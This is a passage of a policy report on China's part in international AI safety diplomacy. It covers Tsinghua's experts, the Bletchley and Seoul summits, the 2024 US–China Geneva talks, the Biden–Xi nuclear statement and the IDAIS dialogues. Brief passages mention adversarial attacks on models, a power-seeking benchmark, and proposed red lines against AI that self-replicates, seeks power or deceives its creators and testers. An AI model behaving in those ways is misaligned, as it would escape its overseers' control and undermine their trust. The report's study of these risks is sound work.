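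The institutes share so many senior people that an outsider can easily lose track of which one someone is representing. Fu is honorary dean of I-AIIG. Yao chairs its academic committee, and Zhang is a member. Xue sits on the academic committee of CISS. Xiao Qian, who helps to run the Brookings dialogue, is deputy director of CISS, vice dean of I-AIIG and head of Tsinghua's office of international affairs, according to the CISS staff list. A foreign organisation that has worked with one of these people can usually reach the others.

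### Why foreign organisers turn to Tsinghua

Organizers of international AI safety meetings want Chinese participants who have scientists' respect, understand the government, speak good English and are free to attend. Ministries and laboratories each meet only some of these requirements. Tsinghua has scientists, a former diplomat and a government adviser on the same campus, all of whom were used to working with foreigners before AI safety became a diplomatic subject.

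Chinese politics makes this combination more valuable. Singer and colleagues explain that policy ideas often reach Chinese leaders mainly through academics, because they bring technical knowledge and news of foreign debates and often advise senior Party figures. Fu and Xue both have this kind of access, and Yao has political standing of his own, since Xi has sent him a public letter praising his scientific work.

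Professors can also go to meetings that would be awkward for officials, such as the crisis simulation in Bali. Yao and Zhang were likewise free to found IDAIS with Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in October 2023, before Chinese officials had attended any international summit on AI safety.

Tsinghua is equally useful as a host. According to CISS, its seminar on the risks of military AI on 1 July 2026 brought researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, part of the Chinese armed forces, together with the UN's disarmament research institute. Foreigners seldom get to discuss AI with Chinese military researchers, and a university seminar is an easier place to do so than a military base or a ministry.

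These advantages reinforce one another. A professor with foreign contacts is more useful to the Chinese government as an adviser, and one with access to the government is more attractive to foreign organisers, so a rival university would have to acquire both the contacts and the access.

### Xue Lan at home and abroad

Xue's career is an example of this. He took an engineering degree in Changchun, in north-eastern China, then went to the United States for two master's degrees at Stony Brook and a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon. He taught at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996, according to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a conference biography from Singapore. He helped to lead Tsinghua's school of public policy from 2000 to 2018, the last ten years as dean. His main fields were science policy and crisis management, and he began working on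 AI later.

Xue is a counsellor to the State Council. He also chairs the national committee that issued AI principles in 2019 and, in 2021, published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues identify this as the first significant appearance of concern about catastrophic AI risk in Chinese policy. Xue also led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it but none will supply enough of it alone.

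He belongs to a UN committee of experts on public administration and to the leadership panel of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. He also runs Schwarzman College, a master's programme at Tsinghua that takes about 80% of its students from outside China. Unusually, he has formal ties to both sides of the best-known US–China dialogue on AI, as a member of the academic committee of CISS and a non-resident senior fellow in the China centre at Brookings. In 2024 he, Yao, Bengio and others warned in a *Science* article of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems.

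Xue can therefore carry ideas from foreign scientific meetings to a Chinese government committee, and explain Chinese policy to Americans who already know him. He could plausibly influence both sides this way, but it is much harder to show that a particular sentence in a Chinese policy came from something he heard abroad, because his private advice is not made public.

Xue Lan's public remarks vary with the audience. In Washington in the spring of 2026, he spoke about existential risk. At a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy that year, he spoke mainly about how China could make better use of AI, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). He compared large language models to the engines of early cars, which changed society only after roads, insurance, driving licences and traffic rules had developed. He was sceptical of claims that artificial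 general intelligence within two or three years will make huge economic growth inevitable. He called for safety auditing and certification, and for humans to keep the final say over AI systems, but he did not discuss human extinction.

The two appearances are compatible, since a talk about the economy suits a conference on the digital economy. Xue has also discussed frontier AI before Chinese audiences, for example at a July 2026 safety forum in Shanghai with Bengio and a senior UN official, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records. Still, foreigners who hear Tsinghua professors only at safety meetings will probably overestimate how much of their work in China concerns catastrophic risk.

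### Tsinghua's safety research

Tsinghua is more prominent in international talks than in technical safety research, where several Chinese institutions are about as strong. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) has the most detailed count of papers on frontier model safety that Chinese researchers wrote or substantially contributed to, covering April 2023 to May 2024. The average rose from six papers a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 in the next six, which implies a total of about 130.

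Concordia then identified the groups behind this work, counting any group with a researcher among the last two or three authors named on at least three of the papers. People listed in those positions usually direct the project. Eleven groups qualified, two of them at Tsinghua: the natural language processing laboratory and Huang Minlie's conversational AI group. Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University also had two each. Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance and Microsoft's Asian research laboratory were among those with one.

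Tsinghua thus had 18% of the leading groups, which is different from its share of papers. Singer and his co-authors call Tsinghua "a top producer of safety-related research" in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a shorter article on the same subject as their Carnegie paper, but give no figure. The Concordia count supports that description but not a stronger one. It ends in spring 2024, just after Tsinghua founded the College of AI.

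Much of the Tsinghua work in Concordia's survey involves attacking models to find their weaknesses. One group, working with the security company RealAI, tested whether altered images could mislead GPT-4V and Bard, then the leading image-reading models from OpenAI and Google. The same group built a team of chatbots to attack systems in which several AI agents work together, and tested the attacks on agents with different roles and levels of responsibility. In more theoretical work, researchers at AIR argued that an AI agent needs to follow human intentions while respecting the conditions it works in and limits on its own time and spending.

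Tests for the most dangerous capabilities came from other institutions. Concordia's examples included SALAD-Bench, from the Shanghai AI Lab, which had more than 200 questions on such dangers, including psychological manipulation. Another benchmark, from Tianjin University, tested for signs that a model sought power or would cooperate with other AI systems. These benchmarks are closer to the tests that the British and American safety institutes run, so they are more useful to a government that wants to compare results.

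Tsinghua researchers have continued to work on current systems. In 2026, they and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group published a five-layer framework for protecting the widely used AI agent OpenClaw at each stage of its operation, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Other Chinese teams released tools that users could apply directly, including a security audit tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute and a software patch from CAICT and two universities.

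### Links with companies

Zhipu AI, the model developer that made a safety pledge at the Seoul summit, began in a Tsinghua computer science laboratory and became a company in 2019. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced that it has a joint research centre on large models with Tsinghua's AIR, which also has agreements with Baidu and Lenovo. In 2018 Tsinghua announced its Institute for Artificial Intelligence at a symposium with Google, planned joint work with the company and appointed Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, as an adviser, according to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018).

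These connections mostly help safety talks. The Brookings dialogue has had too few engineers, and people who have built commercial models can say which safeguards are practical and what they cost. A professor whose former students run a frontier company can also raise foreign concerns directly with the people who train its models, without waiting for a regulator.

AIR still has a conflict of interest, because it exists to help industry grow and strict testing before release could delay products that its partners want to sell. Zhang's record is somewhat reassuring, since the safeguards he endorsed in the London declaration would apply to models like those that Baidu and ByteDance build. But his signature placed no burden on either company. It would be more reassuring if a company-funded Tsinghua institute published an unfavourable safety assessment of its funder's model.

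### How other Chinese institutions compare

Peking University is Tsinghua's closest academic rival. It equalled Tsinghua in Concordia's count, and Yang Yaodong's research there covers the social side of alignment and ways for weaker models to correct stronger ones. But it has been much less prominent in representing China. AI Frontiers names seven leading figures in CnAISDA, the network presented in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Four are from Tsinghua (Yao, Xue, Fu and Xu Wei of IIIS), and none are from Peking University or Fudan. The other three come from the Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tsinghua can also draw on some of Peking University's diplomatic expertise, because Wang Jisi, a senior scholar of international relations there, sits on the academic committee of Tsinghua's CISS.

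Fudan has both technical and policy researchers. Its language-processing group has studied how AI agents can learn social norms and what goes wrong when models use software tools. Its centre for global AI governance prepared *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu et al., 2026) for that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Fudan may gain influence now that WAICO, the new intergovernmental organisation, has been founded in its home city, but it has nobody with Andrew Yao's scientific fame or Fu Ying's rank.

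Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has as much reach as anyone at Tsinghua. He drafted the Beijing AI Principles, has briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility of AI causing human extinction, and served on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. He also directs the Beijing AI Safety Institute, which tests Chinese models. But the Academy depends heavily on him in international safety work, while Tsinghua can send different people to a scientific meeting, a security dialogue and a UN event in the same month.

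The Shanghai AI Lab is a better partner for technical work than Tsinghua. In 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended the lab for research, model evaluation and international cooperation, but recommended I-AIIG only for cooperation. The lab has since used testing software from the British safety institute in its own risk evaluations, which makes its results easier for foreigners to interpret. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a standards working group that first met in March 2026. None of the group's vice-chairs is from Tsinghua. They come from CAICT, the cybersecurity centre CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state security testing centre, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Tsinghua's influence is greatest in diplomacy and advice, while other institutions do more of the standards writing and model testing.

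### Independent experts or a semi-official voice

Foreign participants disagree about whether Tsinghua's experts are independent scholars who have persuaded a cautious government to take AI risk seriously, or whether they present the government's position in a form that foreigners find easier to accept.

CISS comes close to describing itself in the second way. It says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee heads the centre's management committee. When the centre's AI team visited New York in September 2026 for UN meetings and talks with Brookings, one of its stated tasks was to explain China's policy positions. The centre also helps pay for promising students to speak at international forums "as the voice of China". American think tanks also employ former officials, many of whom defend their old policies, but no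 political party has a seat in Brookings' management.

The Party's control over universities also extends to their presidents, who Singer and colleagues note are generally Party officials. A Tsinghua professor probably could not campaign abroad against Chinese AI policy and keep a senior post.

Yao's statements are hard to explain as government messaging. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which the Chinese government uses to promote its AI industry, he said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Chinese leaders had not said anything so stark. Xue has been blunt about the industry. In a 2024 speech in China, he said the country had more than 130 large language models but complained that many were "encapsulated", in effect new packaging around existing models, according to Geopolitechs'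 *Xue Lan most LLMs in China are encapsulated* (2024).

These scholars therefore have real freedom to describe dangers and criticise companies. But neither Yao's warning nor Xue's complaint required them to oppose a government decision, which would be a much stronger test of their independence. Foreign counterparts can use a speaker's institute and subject to help judge how closely the speaker's views reflect the government's. Yao's opinion on whether humans can control a superintelligent system is his own, while a CISS fellow's account of what Beijing might accept in a negotiation is probably close to official thinking and valuable for that reason.

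Singer and colleagues argue that a small group of experts, led by people at Tsinghua, pressed for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes and eventually got one with government backing. They also suggest that a speech by Xi in 2025 may reflect the group's thinking. But they attribute the government's support mainly to its own desire for a larger role in global affairs. Later in 2025, in AI Frontiers, they found that the new body had no dedicated staff or budget and had taken little substantive action against risks that could spread beyond China. Up to that point, Tsinghua's experts had done more to give China a place in international discussions than to change what Chinese developers had to do before releasing a model.

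## 2023 and 2024: The Chinese government joins summits and opens talks with Washington

The Chinese government took part in the first summit on AI safety, which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak wanted governments and companies to discuss the dangers of frontier models, and he had to defend his decision to include China. By then, Tsinghua's scholars had been discussing military AI with Americans for four years.

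### The argument over the invitation

In August 2023 the British and Japanese governments disagreed over whether to invite China to Britain's AI summit, according to Global Times' *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023). LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported on 19 September that Britain had invited China, when the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act had strained relations with Beijing. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

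The loudest objections came from Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and wrote to ask him to withdraw it (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). In the letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. She also pointed out that Dowden himself had ordered Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks in 2020. Another senior Conservative, Iain Duncan Smith, compared the invitation to "letting the cat in with canaries", according to Dao Insights.

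Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers, as Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. His argument is consistent with Truss's description of Beijing, because a government that uses AI for surveillance can also have companies capable of building a dangerous model, and a safety agreement that leaves those companies out has a large gap. Truss's objection applies more strongly to sharing sensitive test methods with China than to signing a general statement with it.

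The organisers eventually drew roughly that line. According to Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, writing in The Wire China (2023), many of the "like-minded" governments wanted to settle their own approach to frontier AI before deciding how to include an authoritarian country. Under what Triolo called a "strange compromise", the leader of the Chinese delegation could attend a ministerial meeting on the second day, but not a later session for like-minded governments and industry leaders.

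Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that the summit would bring the two powers together. He told Henshall that American diplomats often complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. He also thought that China might gain from joining safety talks even if it was not concerned about safety, because the talks could give it time to develop its own AI. But he partly blamed the United States, which he said had declared "something close to economic war" on China by restricting its access to advanced chips.

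Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while on bad terms. His comparison works best for the risk that terrorists or other third parties will misuse AI, since the two superpowers were mainly trying to keep nuclear weapons from others. It applies less well to the risk of losing control of AI, because each government would have to restrain its own developers.

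### Who attended Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and shared the stage at the opening session with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, Alibaba and Tencent. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, gave other participants Concordia's first survey of AI safety work in China. Tsinghua is not on the list, so any of its scholars who attended came with another delegation.

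Alibaba and Tencent sent only regional managers, while OpenAI and Inflection sent their chief executives and Microsoft sent its president. Baidu was invited but did not attend, and Triolo thought this was probably because Chinese officials had not given it clear instructions. He was almost certain that the organisers had not invited Huawei or ByteDance.

Wu told the summit that AI must stay under human control and that developing countries needed a larger voice. He said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Drexel took as a reference to American chip controls. He also defended open release, in which developers publish AI models for anyone to download and change. Some Western experts had begun to worry about this because a developer cannot recall a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Chinese companies, which had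 less access to advanced chips, benefited from open release.

The most practical agreement at Bletchley did not include China. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss testing new models before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcome, names no Chinese participant. It records that the governments planned to build up their own testing capacity, develop shared methods and pass results to other countries where a model would be used.

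Accounts differ on why Chinese companies were absent from the agreement. Triolo wrote that Alibaba and Tencent "did not back" it, which suggests that they had a choice. But Dowden had said beforehand that Britain would reserve some sessions for like-minded countries, and the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a meeting on AI's safety and security risks. The companies' absence is therefore poor evidence that they, or Beijing, had rejected outside testing.

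### What the declaration committed China to

China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the summit's main text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people failed to keep a system aligned with human intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

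The governments' promises were much weaker than their warnings. They resolved to identify and study together the risks that concerned them all, and to write their own national policies on those risks. They also agreed to support an international network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and mentioned testing as one way to meet it. But they did not require any test, define a level of danger at which a developer must stop, or create a body to check on anyone.

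The signatories also accepted that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so Beijing and Washington could both sign without changing any domestic rules. Chinese experts had put a similar reservation into the national AI principles of 2019.

Chinese officials nonetheless built on the declaration in later statements. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi both called for measures to prevent loss of human control over AI. At Davos in January 2024, Li spoke of "red lines" that AI must not cross, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. In May, China and France spoke well of the declaration in a joint statement, and China offered to help prepare the upcoming summit in France.

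Domestic policy moved more slowly. In the same survey, Concordia found no new binding Chinese regulation on frontier AI in the six months after Bletchley. The premier's annual report to the legislature in March 2024 promoted the use of AI across the economy but did not mention large models. Bletchley probably made it easier for Chinese leaders to talk about catastrophic risk, but there is little sign that it changed what they required of developers in that period.

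### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China released its own programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Triolo wrote that the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry had drafted it. The foreign ministry published it on 20 October, three days after the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips.

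The Chinese government called for technologies to govern AI and for "the use of AI technologies to prevent AI risks". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes the passage. The government also said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, a point Wu repeated at Bletchley. Triolo read part of the text as a barely disguised attack on American export controls. The government supported discussions within the United Nations to establish an international body to govern AI.

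China could sign the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later because the two texts overlap a good deal. Both treat AI risks as a problem for international cooperation. The Bletchley signatories also welcomed help for developing countries that wanted to build AI capacity, which Beijing has promoted more than most Western governments have.

They conflict over who should make the rules. The Bletchley signatories planned to work through "existing international fora" and further summits, where the host decides whom to invite and can close some sessions, as Beijing had just seen. In a UN body, China would not need an invitation and could count on support from many developing countries. Western governments had a reason to prefer smaller meetings, because a small group that agrees on the danger can start testing models sooner than nearly 200 states can agree on a text.

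Washington and Beijing also disagree about access to technology. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention chips or export controls. Washington defends its controls on national security grounds, while Beijing's claim of equal rights implies that no country may hold back another's AI industry. A government can sign both the declaration and Beijing's text without contradicting itself, but it cannot avoid the disagreement once someone proposes restricting a chip or a downloadable model for safety reasons.

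### The United Nations, Seoul and Shanghai

The UN, Beijing's preferred forum, was already taking up the subject. In October 2023 the secretary-general appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity. They included Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was also a member, according to the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025).

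Neither is from Tsinghua, but Zhang has the same kind of access to officials that makes Tsinghua's professors useful. According to Concordia, she led the drafting of an unofficial proposal for a national AI law, published in March 2024. Officials from the legislature, the Cyberspace Administration and the foreign and science ministries later attended a meeting to discuss it.

In the General Assembly, China and the United States supported each other's AI resolutions in 2024. China joined more than 120 countries in co-sponsoring an American resolution, which the assembly adopted unanimously in March. Much of it concerned development, but it also encouraged countries to test and evaluate AI systems, let outsiders report misuse and share information about risks. China then sponsored a resolution, "Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence", which the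 assembly adopted on 1 July with American support. This resolution focused on helping developing countries pursue AI in a "non-discriminatory" environment, according to a commentary in Project Syndicate.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so China and the United States could support them without taking on legal obligations. The Chinese resolution deals less with safety than the American one. Its main value to Beijing was diplomatic, because it presented China as the country that would help others obtain AI while Washington restricted exports.

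China was more reserved at the second AI safety summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, than it had been six months earlier at Bletchley, where it signed a declaration alongside the United States. The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia among the participants. But China signed neither the Seoul Declaration nor the broader ministerial statement, the two main government texts. A small group of mostly Western and allied governments adopted the declaration, along with a statement on cooperation between safety institutes. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did make a company pledge at the summit.

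In July the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai issued the Shanghai Declaration, which supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Like the Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for both safety and development. Hosting the conference let China set the agenda and choose the guests, as Britain had done at Bletchley. But governments had not negotiated and signed the declaration, so it shows what Beijing wanted more than what other countries had accepted.

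### The Geneva talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Xi and Wang Yi seemed convinced that the technology required some form of cooperation. He added that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time.

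The meeting took six months to arrange. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced during a visit to China in April 2024 that the talks would cover the risks of advanced AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May.

#### The delegations and their agendas

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. They brought colleagues from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American and Oceanian department, led the Chinese side and brought officials from five other government and Party bodies.

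Neither the White House (2024) nor the Chinese foreign ministry, whose account Geopolitechs translated, listed anyone from a defence ministry among the delegates. That limited what the delegations could settle about military AI. At the time, however, the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported. A senior American official would not say whether nuclear weapons would be a priority in Geneva when journalists asked, according to BusinessLIVE (2024).

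The U.S. side wanted to discuss the technical risks of AI, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", according to an official quoted in Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). Each side would also explain what it was doing at home. U.S. officials ruled out a joint statement, joint research on frontier AI and bargaining over export controls. Breaking Defense (2024) described them as working hard to lower expectations.

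China's agenda was broader. Its foreign ministry said the two sides would discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item left room for China to raise export controls, which the Americans had already said they would not negotiate.

#### Two accounts of one meeting

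Both governments afterwards called the discussion constructive and said they had explained their approaches to AI risk. The White House also said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", while the Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure, and repeated that the UN should lead on global governance. Keaten and Chan put this contrast in the headline of their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024).

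The Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gave a harsher account, drawing on four people who had attended. They recalled that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said that Beijing naturally viewed American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap".

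The article includes no Chinese participant's account of events, and the Chinese position was less evasive than the Americans made it sound. The US government was restricting the chips that Chinese companies needed to develop frontier AI. It wanted China to discuss the dangers of that technology but refused to discuss the restrictions. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably suspect that any agreed limit would preserve the American lead.

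The dismissal of runaway AI is harder to explain, because Li Qiang had talked about red lines in public four months earlier. The choice of delegates may be part of the reason, since diplomats from the North American department knew the disputes between the two countries far better than the research on loss of control. Sullivan suggested that China's leaders found the most extreme risks abstract because they cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about building artificial general intelligence.

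Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks as a State Department official, does not believe China was uninterested in such systems. He argued in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had fallen behind because they lacked computing power. If he is right, Chinese officials had a reason to play down the frontier risks in 2024, since serious talks could have led to limits before China caught up.

Some experts outside government viewed the meeting more favorably. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024), Xu and Sun, who is a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, called it a crucial step. They wanted scientists and company experts to work on safety benchmarks and test procedures in unofficial talks. Such experts might also have given the Geneva delegations something to discuss besides each other's policies.

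#### Why no second round followed

Many observers expected another meeting. Geopolitechs thought a second round was likely because both sides' closing language reaffirmed open communication and the presidents' agreement. The next official AI dialogue came more than two years later. China Daily reported it after He Lifeng met Scott Bessent in New York in September 2026.

The dispute over export controls was an early explanation for the lack of a second meeting. A commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned within a week that the "stern stance" in China's account showed how easily wider disputes could derail the talks. The export control dispute probably made a second meeting less attractive, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The United States still had its controls firmly in place in 2026, when the two governments were planning new talks, according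 to The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks*.

American politics explains the later part of the gap. Sullivan said he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that the team took a more hands-off view of AI and did not seem interested. The State Department post that Center had held also disappeared in the change of government.

This doesn't explain why the two sides didn't meet again in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. Asia Society argues that the channel was weak from the beginning because both governments had staffed it with generalists, who lacked technical expertise and authority over frontier models. This fits what happened, since no agency on either side had tests to compare or a decision waiting for the next meeting, and neither side lost much by not holding one. The diplomats might have met again anyway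 if Beijing had felt more urgency, but Sullivan's account suggests that Chinese leaders saw no need to hurry.

### The nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi went further than their delegations had when they met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

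The agreement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a military could keep to it and still use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or recommend a response. People often describe it as broader than that. The Times, for example, reported that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, a phrase that usually covers the whole system of sensors, communications and planning through which leaders direct their nuclear forces.

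Those uses carry their own risks. For example, an AI system might report an attack and recommend immediate retaliation when a president has only a few minutes to decide. A human would formally be in control, but the decision would depend heavily on a machine whose reasoning nobody had time to check. The presidents did not say how much independent judgement human control requires.

Their statement is also a political commitment, not a treaty. It includes no inspections or penalties, and it does not cover conventional weapons or other nuclear powers. Biden left office about two months later. Checking compliance would be difficult because the relevant software is part of some of the most secret systems either country has.

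Still, the statement was a real change for China. The United States already held the same position, and American officials had been pressing Beijing to commit to it as recently as May. China's arsenal was also growing quickly. RSIS cited an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in early 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile. As China adds weapons and the systems to manage them, foreign diplomats and any cautious officers in China's own forces can cite Xi's public commitment.

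Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could settle something on AI. It did not lead to more agreements while Biden was in office, and the Trump administration at first did not pursue the subject. By May 2026, however, industry insiders were advising the White House to seek similar narrow deals with Beijing on particular risks instead of one sweeping agreement, according to The Times.

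## 2023 to 2026: Scientists' dialogues and joint reports on AI risk

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, scientists from China and the West agreed on much tougher demands than any government would sign there. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. They published their statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It was the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which held its fifth in April 2026.

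The founders wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare the ground for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

### Organisers, money and method

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, ran the Oxford meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, has run the series since. The forum began as a FAR.AI project in 2023 and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

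The Forum holds its meetings with local partners. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records BAAI as the partner in Beijing. The Berggruen Institute helped to host the meeting in Venice, and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative helped to host the one in London. The partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. A state-backed laboratory therefore supported each meeting in China.

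Much of the known funding comes from American philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. That avoids an obvious conflict of interest, though a Chinese sceptic could point out that meetings warning of catastrophic risk are funded by American donors who worry about it.

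IDAIS's own website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, describes the participants as leading scientists but gives no criteria for choosing them. The signatures suggest that the local hosts have considerable influence over the choice. Three people from BAAI signed in Beijing but none in Shanghai, where five people from the two host institutes signed.

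Participants write each statement during the meeting. In Beijing, they spent the first day discussing technical risks and possible regulation, and wrote a statement based on the discussion. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The Venice meeting followed the same order, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was among the guests on the second day. About 20 to 30 people have to accept the wording within a few days. That gives them time to agree on principles and lists of measures, but little time to agree on how to carry out a test.

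### Oxford, Beijing and Venice: audits, red lines and emergency plans

According to AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)*, the Oxford signatories wanted governments to make developers register advanced models, submit to outside audits and immediately shut down any unsafe system. They also proposed an international regulator and wanted developers to spend about 30% of their research budgets on safety. The Bletchley Declaration, published the next day, did not require any of these measures.

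CHAI's press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes the founders, who stressed different things. Bengio called on developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training and deploying a system, and Russell said that developers who could not do this should not be allowed to build one. Zhang asked for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao asked the world to work together. Zhang and Yao, the two Tsinghua professors, signed stricter demands than they made in these remarks.

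The scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and turned from supervising developers to agreeing on what nobody should build. Their red lines would prohibit developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. A developer would have to stop once a system gained such an ability, even if it had not hurt anyone. This only works if someone can test for the ability reliably, and a system that can deceive its creators may also be able to deceive its testers.

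IDAIS reported that the Chinese officials who heard the proposal "expressed enthusiasm" for it, but did not name the officials or mention any promise to act.

The Venice meeting, from 5 to 8 September 2024, dealt with the institutions that such limits would need. The signatories described AI safety as a "global public good", the idea that Xue Lan and several Chinese institutions had developed in their own paper that year. They made three proposals:

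- **Emergency preparedness.** States would set up agreements and institutions to coordinate their response to AI risks. Experts and safety authorities would create systems for reporting incidents and plan for emergencies. Countries could enforce agreed standards by refusing market access to those who broke them.
- **Safety assurance.** Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.
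- **Verification.** Governments and funders would pay for research into ways of checking the safety claims of developers and states.

The second proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator could stop a model without first showing that it was dangerous. Any agreement between China and the United States would depend on the third, because neither government would restrain its own companies based only on the other's word. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) notes that the signatories also encouraged states to set up AI safety institutes, as Britain and the United States had done.

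### Shanghai and London: deception, then misuse

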